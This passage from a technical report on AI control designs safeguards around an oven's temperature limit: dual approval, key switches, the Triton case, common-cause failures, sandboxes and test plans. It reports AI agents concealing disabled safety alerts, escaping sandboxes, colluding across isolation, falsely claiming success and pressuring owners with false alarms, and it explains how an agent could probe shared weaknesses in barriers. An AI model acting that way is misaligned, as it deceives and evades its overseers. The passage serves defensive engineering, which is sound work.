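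If a change needs only one engineer's signature, an attacker can obtain that engineer's signing key or get the engineer to approve the change by mistake. Requiring two signatures makes both attacks harder. If each engineer would wrongly approve a dangerous change 10% of the time, and they judge independently, both would approve it only 1% of the time.

Real reviewers are rarely that independent. Suppose the second engineer simply copies the first one's decision in half of all cases. The chance that both approve a dangerous change is then

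0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

or 5.5%, which is not much better than one careful reviewer. The owners can reduce copying by having each engineer record a decision before seeing the other's. The safety device must also verify both signatures itself. If a workflow program collects the approvals and then signs the change with a single key, an attacker needs only that program.

Two approvers are also harder to reach than one. If each is available 90% of the time, both are available 81% of the time. Allowing any two of three approvers to authorise a change raises this to about 97%. But a controller could then submit its proposal to all three, which would raise the chance of getting at least two wrong approvals from 1% to 2.8%, even if the approvers are independent.

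A physical key switch, when turned one way, connects the circuit that writes to the limit's memory and, when turned the other way, disconnects it. While the circuit is disconnected, no message from the controller can change the limit, even one with a valid signature.

| Arrangement | What an attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | One key, or one person who approves | A single mistake is enough |
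| Two approvers | Two keys, or two people who approve | The second may copy the first |
| Key switch | Someone at the oven, or a switch left on | It does not check which change goes in |

An oven with both the key switch and the signature check would be safer than an oven with only one of them. The switch restricts when the limits can be changed, and if someone left it in the wrong position, the oven would still accept only signed changes.

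### Triton and the key left in program mode

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were there to shut equipment down if conditions became dangerous. Each had a key switch with a "run" position that protected its memory and a "program" position that allowed changes. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, states that the malware needed the switch to be in the program position.

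Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) quotes Andrew Kling, a cybersecurity director at Schneider Electric, as saying that the plant had left the key in program mode. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) says instead that the attackers put it there. Kling's version is more plausible, because the attackers worked remotely and someone has to turn the key by hand. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, suggests that staff left six controllers in program mode to avoid a ten-minute walk from the control room. This is a guess, but people often leave inconvenient protections switched off.

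Kling had an interest in stressing the customer's mistakes. The key was not the only failure, as the plant had also connected its safety system to a network that the attackers could reach. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) adds that the malware exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, operators at the plant saw alarms about program mode but dismissed them, because their procedures required only one acknowledgement a day. On 2 June, the malware accidentally shut down one controller. Engineers took this for a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted a week later. *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (Dark Reading, 2019) quotes Schneider Electric as saying that the controller's processors lost their memory when the plant disconnected them from power, so its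 laboratory could not have identified an attack.

On 4 August, six controllers detected a fault in their own programs and shut the plant down safely. Nobody was hurt, but the plant lost ten days of operation and about $938,000 in revenue. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate, said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. According to WaterISAC, he later recalled that the investigators could not rely on the integrity of the safety systems after the plant restarted.

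By then, turning the keys back to "run" would not have solved the problem. The attackers could communicate with an infected controller whatever the position of its key, according to Idaho National Laboratory. If an oven's owners find the switch in the wrong position, they should therefore save a copy of the device's memory as evidence, then reload the checker and the limit from a trusted source.

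Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities Security Bulletin* (2020) recommends an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises removing and securing the key. An alarm alone seems inadequate, since the plant's operators had one and ignored it. On an oven, the same switch could disconnect the heater while in the program position, so anyone who forgot to turn it back would find out when the next batch didn't heat up. A refinery may not be able to do this, because its engineers sometimes have to update a controller while the plant is running.

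### When an AI drafts the change

An AI controller may be the first to detect that a limit is wrong, because it monitors every batch. Letting it draft a proposal to change the limit is reasonable as long as people write or check the number they sign. The danger is that the engineer has only the controller's own reasons, data and summary to judge the proposal by.

A proposal can mislead without containing a false statement. In one of the OpenAI incidents described earlier, an agent truthfully reported that it had sent no messages but did not mention that it had switched off the safety alerts. An oven's controller could likewise report forty good batches at 179 °C and leave out the two that smoked.

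How much a persuasive argument should count depends on whether the controller could have produced it for an unsafe change too. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 70% chance that 185 °C is safe. If the controller can write an equally convincing case either way, reading it should leave the estimate at 70%. Now suppose a laboratory heats sample parts to 185 °C in another oven. If safe changes pass this test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5:

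(70 ÷ 30) × 9.5 ≈ 22

This corresponds to a probability of about 96%. The test is valuable because its result depends on the coating and not on how well the controller writes.

For this change, the approver should get the data sheet directly from the supplier, the temperature record from the safety device's own sensor, and a fire risk calculation from someone who has not relied on the controller's figures. The engineers should also be able to refuse the change without winning an argument with the AI. It can answer every objection within seconds, and a tired person may run out of objections while the change is still unsafe.

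A second approver helps only if that person reviews the evidence independently. If both engineers read the same AI-written summary, one misleading sentence could persuade them both. Ideally, the second approver's pay and targets would also not depend on the oven's output.

### When the limit is wrong and urgent

If the oven could dry 20 parts an hour with the new coating, a review lasting two eight-hour shifts prevents it from drying 320 parts. If a fire would cause a loss equivalent to 100,000 parts, the review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a fire by more than 320 ÷ 100,000, or about 1 in 300. A review that finds nothing wrong year after year may not reduce the chance by that much, and the owners should shorten it before their staff start looking for ways around it.

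Delay is more dangerous when the present limit is too high. If a new batch of coating gives off fumes that ignite at 175 °C, nobody should have to find two engineers before acting. Lowering the limit could require only one engineer's signature, and any operator should be able to stop the oven without a signature. Raising the limit again would require both signatures. The voting rules in *Guillotine* have the same asymmetry.

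This gives an attacker an easy way to stop production. A controller might even trigger false alarms until the owners, tired of losing batches, agreed to raise the limit. But with an oven, losing production is usually better than exceeding a safe limit.

An infusion pump has a maximum dose, but a patient in an emergency may need more within minutes. Designers can provide a temporary override that a clinician activates at the pump, with a fixed ceiling and a fixed duration. The controller must have no way to activate or extend the override. The pump should time the override on its own clock and then return to the ordinary limit automatically, but it should warn the clinician first because an abrupt reduction could also harm the patient.

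## Shared failures and the cost of combining barriers

The oven's owners can combine these protections, for example by running the checker in its own virtual machine and also installing a separate safety device with its own relay. Either barrier alone should keep the chamber at or below 180 °C, so the oven overheats only if both fail on the same occasion. How often that happens depends mostly on what the two barriers have in common.

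### Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands

A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act, such as a request for full power when the chamber is already too hot. Suppose each barrier fails on one demand in 1,000, so that p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance that both barriers fail on the same demand is

p × p = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Engineers call a single fault that defeats two or more barriers a common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it, as the safety certification company exida explains, is a number called the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of failures that affect both barriers. If β is 0.05, then 5% of each barrier's failures are shared and only the other 95% are independent. The chance that both barriers fail becomes

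βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)²

= 0.00005 + 0.0000009

≈ 0.000051

or about 5.1 in 100,000. That is 51 times the figure for independent barriers.

| Shared failures (β) | Chance that both barriers fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

With β at 5%, the shared failures account for about 98% of the total. Adding a third barrier that depended on the same shared part would reduce the total by less than 2%, while cutting β to 0.5% would reduce it by a factor of more than eight. The owners would therefore gain more from separating their two existing barriers than from buying a third.

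According to exida, the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors and valves. Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist about the equipment's design, separation and maintenance, which involves a lot of judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) instead bases its values for the petroleum industry on operating experience. Even a rough estimate is better than none. Zio (2025) warns that ignoring dependent failures leads to a "gross underestimation of risk".

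These ranges don't cover software bugs well. If both barriers run the same faulty comparison, any request that triggers the bug gets past both, so β is 1 for that bug. Having two teams write separate programs helps less than expected. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

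### What separate barriers share

The virtual machine and the safety device might still have any of these parts in common:

| Shared part | How it could defeat both barriers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | It stops while the heater is on, and neither check runs | Use a second processor |
| Power supply | A drop in voltage corrupts both stored limits | Use two supplies, and a relay that opens without power |
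| Clock | It runs slow, so both checks come late and old approvals stay valid | Give the device its own clock |
| Firmware | One faulty update goes to both | Update them on different days |
| Compiler | It mistranslates the same comparison in both programs | Use different compilers |
| Administrator account | One stolen password opens both limits to changes | Give the accounts to different people |
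| Network service | Both load their settings from the same server | Keep the safety device off the network |

The last of these is easy to overlook because the owners allow the connection on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal security tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate many of the agents from one another, but they communicated through a software package service they were all allowed to use.

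Extreme environmental conditions and human error can also cause shared failures, according to Zio, who cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker there used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a cable seal. The fire damaged cables that ran close together and served several safety systems. An oven's technician could cause a shared failure by calibrating both temperature sensors against the same faulty thermometer.

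The two failures also need not begin at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes a nuclear industry definition that includes faults within a short interval of each other, and a NASA definition that covers a whole mission. For the oven, the relevant period is the time between tests. If corrosive fumes jam a relay in March and damage a sensor in May, and nobody tests either until June, the oven has no protection for the last few weeks before the test.

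### An opponent who looks for the shared part

The figure of 5.1 in 100,000 describes random faults. It holds only if nobody chooses demands to make the barriers fail. But a controller that is trying to reach 200 °C can vary its requests, learn from each refusal, and concentrate on whatever both barriers depend on.

Even when faults are random, a controller can get past both barriers by repeating forbidden requests. If each request had an independent chance of success, a controller that made one every ten seconds would succeed about once every 55 hours on average.

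A software flaw is worse than a random failure because once an opponent finds a request that exploits it, the same request will usually work again. Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that an unprivileged program could exploit with complete reliability. If the owners had put the controller and the checker in separate containers on that kernel, the chance of defeating both would have been close to 1 for anyone who knew about the flaw and close to 0 for anyone who didn't, so no single value of β could describe both cases.

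An attacker can also cause faults that would otherwise be rare accidents, for example by using Rowhammer to induce memory errors. The beta factor remains useful for threat level 1, where the cause is a bug or a failing component. From level 2 upwards, the owners should ask what an attacker would have to find or control to defeat both barriers at once.

### Can isolation hold against a capable agent?

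Security specialists and AI researchers disagree about whether better barriers would contain the most capable AI agents. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes two camps. The security camp thinks engineers already know how to build effective sandboxes but AI companies haven't built them properly. The alignment camp thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a way past any sandbox, so developers have to make sure that escaping isn't one of its goals.

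The best evidence for the security camp is that many of the failed sandboxes were poor. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped similarly, and that the escape surprised only people who assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Green agrees that the companies have not been containing their agents correctly. He concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame.

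This camp also argues that training and classifiers fall short of security standards. In a blog post on AI safety and security, Alderson points out that they reduce bad behaviour without eliminating it, whereas security engineers expect the fix for a known flaw to work every time. He also distinguishes detection from containment. If staff investigate an alarm but let the agent continue, the agent has not been contained.

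Better-built virtual machines do seem harder to escape. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that the agent that escaped an ordinary virtual machine failed to escape Firecracker, a purpose-built minimal one, although the tester thought it might have succeeded with more time. This single trial is some evidence for using small hypervisors, but it doesn't show that any of them is safe.

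The alignment camp's best argument applies even to an agent without superhuman hacking skills. An agent needs information and tools to be useful, and each connection that supplies them passes through the barrier with the owners' permission. Green compares this to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The barrier forces all traffic through the permitted connections, but somebody still has to inspect that traffic. AI agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it. The owners then have to trust that model, which raises the alignment problem again.

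A model that guards another may also share its weaknesses. Green cites analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to review other agents' transcripts. They found that it "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. An agent and a guard with similar training could have a high β.

An agent can also cause harm while staying inside the barrier. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that an agent restricted to a project's folder could still alter a tool there that the user later runs without restrictions. The industry group CoSAI describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. Green worries most about agents that never escape but follow the instructions of someone who has no right to give them.

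These arguments show that isolation is not enough for such agents, but alignment is not enough either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares a model that is always harmless to software that is always harmless, and notes that decades of security practice have shown the limits of relying on such software. Isolation also limits the damage when training fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the potential damage keeps growing because its agents have more access.

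Much of the disagreement depends on what has to pass through the barrier. The security camp is probably right about the oven's power requests, which a short program can check as numbers. Its case is weaker for a coding agent that exchanges text and programs with thousands of strangers online. If such an agent plans the oven's schedule, the owners should keep its internet access separate from the checker and let only the power request through the barrier.

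Companies also may not use the barriers they describe. James Mickens, whose Guillotine design was described earlier, told the Harvard Gazette in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that outsiders can't fully verify the companies' accounts of their own incidents. He considers making sure that AI companies use the available protections a key challenge.

### How long each check takes

Every barrier adds delay, because the controller's request has to cross it and an answer has to come back. The fastest crossing is a message between two processes. In *From L3 to seL4* (2013), Kevin Elphinstone and Gernot Heiser report that a one-way message on seL4 took 316 processor cycles, or about 0.32 microseconds, on a 1 GHz Arm Cortex-A9. A request and its answer would take twice that, plus the time for the check. Messages between Linux processes usually take longer.

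A virtual machine exit is a switch from the guest to the hypervisor. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the processor saves the guest's registers, records the reason for the exit, and restores the hypervisor's state. The hypervisor then handles the request and resumes the guest. In *ARM Virtualization* (2016), Christoffer Dall and colleagues timed an empty request to the Linux hypervisor KVM. It took 1,300 cycles on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon server and 6,500 on a 2.4 GHz Arm server, where KVM had to save much more of the processor's state. Forwarding the request to a checker in another virtual machine would add to this time.

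A switch into a protected hardware mode can take far longer. *RealmEye* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting virtual machines under Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which prevents the ordinary hypervisor from accessing their memory. Reading a single register took a median of 502 microseconds. The slowest basic operation inside the protected monitor took only 4,523 cycles, so most of the time was spent on the switch and the path through KVM, including a wait for the guest to stop. A checker that didn't have to stop a guest first might well be faster.

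| Crossing | Platform | Time (microseconds) | Share of a 1-millisecond loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message between processes, one way | seL4, 1 GHz Arm Cortex-A9 | 0.32 | 0.03% |
| Virtual machine exit and return | KVM, 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon | 0.62 | 0.06% |
| Virtual machine exit and return | KVM, 2.4 GHz Arm server | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| Request to a protected monitor and back | KVM with Arm CCA | 502 | 50% |
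| Eight-byte message to a separate device, one way | CAN bus at 500,000 bits a second | 270 | 27% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. CAN is a common cable system for industrial equipment and vehicles, and a standard CAN message with eight bytes of data takes up to about 135 bits. The calculation does not include the device's own processing time.

None of these delays matters for the oven. A chamber that warms by 3 °C a second gains 0.0015 °C during a 502-microsecond request, and nearly 8,000 such requests would fit into the heater's 4-second lag. The owners can choose the strongest barrier without considering its speed.

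A motor controller that runs every millisecond has much less time to spare. One request through the protected monitor would leave it 498 microseconds to read the sensors and calculate the next command, and two requests would not fit in the cycle. *RealmEye* suggests batching several commands to reduce the delay per command, but a motor loop needs each answer before the next cycle begins. A better design would put the checker and the motor's registers on the same side of the barrier, so that only the proposed command has to cross. A separate device with a mechanical relay adds a further delay because the relay's contacts typically take several milliseconds to open. It can cut the motor's power in an emergency but can't correct individual commands.

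Researchers often report the average slowdown of a whole program, which looks much better than the worst case. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured a slowdown of 0.77% when its workload ran in a confidential virtual machine with AMD's SEV-SNP, and 6.18% when the project's own software layer was included. *The Road to Trust* (2024), which builds enclaves inside such virtual machines, found that switching into or out of an enclave took about twice as long as on Intel's SGX. Programs that mostly calculate slowed by less than 2%, but those with a lot of input and output slowed by up to 15.68%. A controller that exchanges a message every millisecond is closer to the programs with a lot of input and output, and its designer needs to know the worst-case slowdown rather than the average.

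### What a separate device adds to the bill

The software barriers mostly use a processor that the owners already have. A separate safety device for the oven needs its own processor or circuit, power supply, temperature sensor, relay, wiring and locked enclosure. Each part can also fail and stop production, so the owners need spares and someone who can fit them.

Certification may cost more than the parts, though companies rarely publish what they pay. Under IEC 61508, an assessor examines how the manufacturer specified, designed and tested the device, as well as how often its hardware is likely to fail. Changing the device's software can require repeating some of that work.

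This expense is also a reason to put the limit in a separate device. If the limit were inside the AI controller, the assessor would have to assess the whole controller, and might have to repeat the work for each new version of the model. With a separate device, the owners can replace the model every month without changing the certified part. They still have to check that the new model doesn't need anything the device was not designed for, such as faster heating.

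### Testing the combination

The owners can test the barriers without overheating anything by connecting a lamp in place of the heating element and feeding simulated temperatures to the sensor inputs. If a barrier fails, the lamp lights. SandboxEscapeBench, the UK AI Security Institute's container benchmark, takes a similar precaution. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), each container runs inside a virtual machine and the agent's task is to retrieve a harmless file, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

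For each threat level, somebody then attempts the forbidden change:

| Level | Attempt | Result the owners want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test routine in the controller stores 200 at the limit's address | The write fails and the lamp goes out |
| 2 | The controller's account edits the settings file and submits an unsigned change | Both attempts fail |
| 3 | Test code in the controller's process sends malformed messages and tries to open the heater's device file | The checker keeps running and the file stays closed |
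| 4 | A test module in the controller's kernel writes to the checker's memory and the heater's registers | The hardware blocks both writes |
| 5 | A test device writes to the limit's memory page, and a tester offers the checker unsigned firmware | The IOMMU blocks the write and the checker rejects the firmware |
| 6 | A technician moves a sensor, and an engineer receives a persuasive but false case for 200 °C | The device cuts the power and the engineer refuses |

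After every attempt, a tester should confirm which limit is in force, as after an authorised change, and measure the current through the lamp. The controller's own report is not enough, because some models in SandboxEscapeBench announced success before they had completed the task, and a controller could also mistakenly report that an attempt had failed.

Passing all six tests doesn't show which barrier was responsible. The owners should repeat the tests with the checker in the virtual machine disabled, and again with only the safety device disabled, for 18 tests in all. Some of the repeats will probably fail. For example, without the safety device, a compromised hypervisor may be able to light the lamp. The owners would then know that they have only one barrier at level 5, even if the calculation for two barriers gives a better result.

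In a fail-closed design, removing the checker should stop the heater before the test begins. The tester should record that as the first result, then continue with a substitute checker that approves everything. Somebody must remove the substitute afterwards, because an attacker would want such a checker in place.

The same method works for the shared parts. The tester interrupts the power, stops the clock, disconnects the network service and locks the administrator account, one at a time, and each time confirms that the lamp goes out or the other barrier still works. These tests are the most likely to reveal a common-cause failure.

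Published scoring systems can miss such failures. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the company Coder, recommends a scale that rates seven layers of a sandbox separately. A layer scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The scale helps identify a weak layer, but two layers can both score 3 while depending on the same kernel.

How often to test depends on how long a hidden fault would otherwise last. Suppose a relay's contacts weld together once in 50 years on average. If the owners test it once a year, the fault will have existed for half a year on average when they find it, so the relay fails on about

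0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01

or 1 in 100 demands. Testing every month reduces this to 1 in 1,200.

Testing can't confirm the combined figure directly. To be 95% confident that one barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the oven's owners would need about 3,000 random tests without a failure. For the combined figure of 5.1 in 100,000, they would need about 59,000. No number of random tests would give the same confidence against an opponent who searches for a flaw, so the owners also need people or AI agents to try to defeat the barriers deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls for continued testing because the institute expects models to become better at escaping. The owners should repeat their own tests whenever they change the heater, the firmware or the model that controls the oven.
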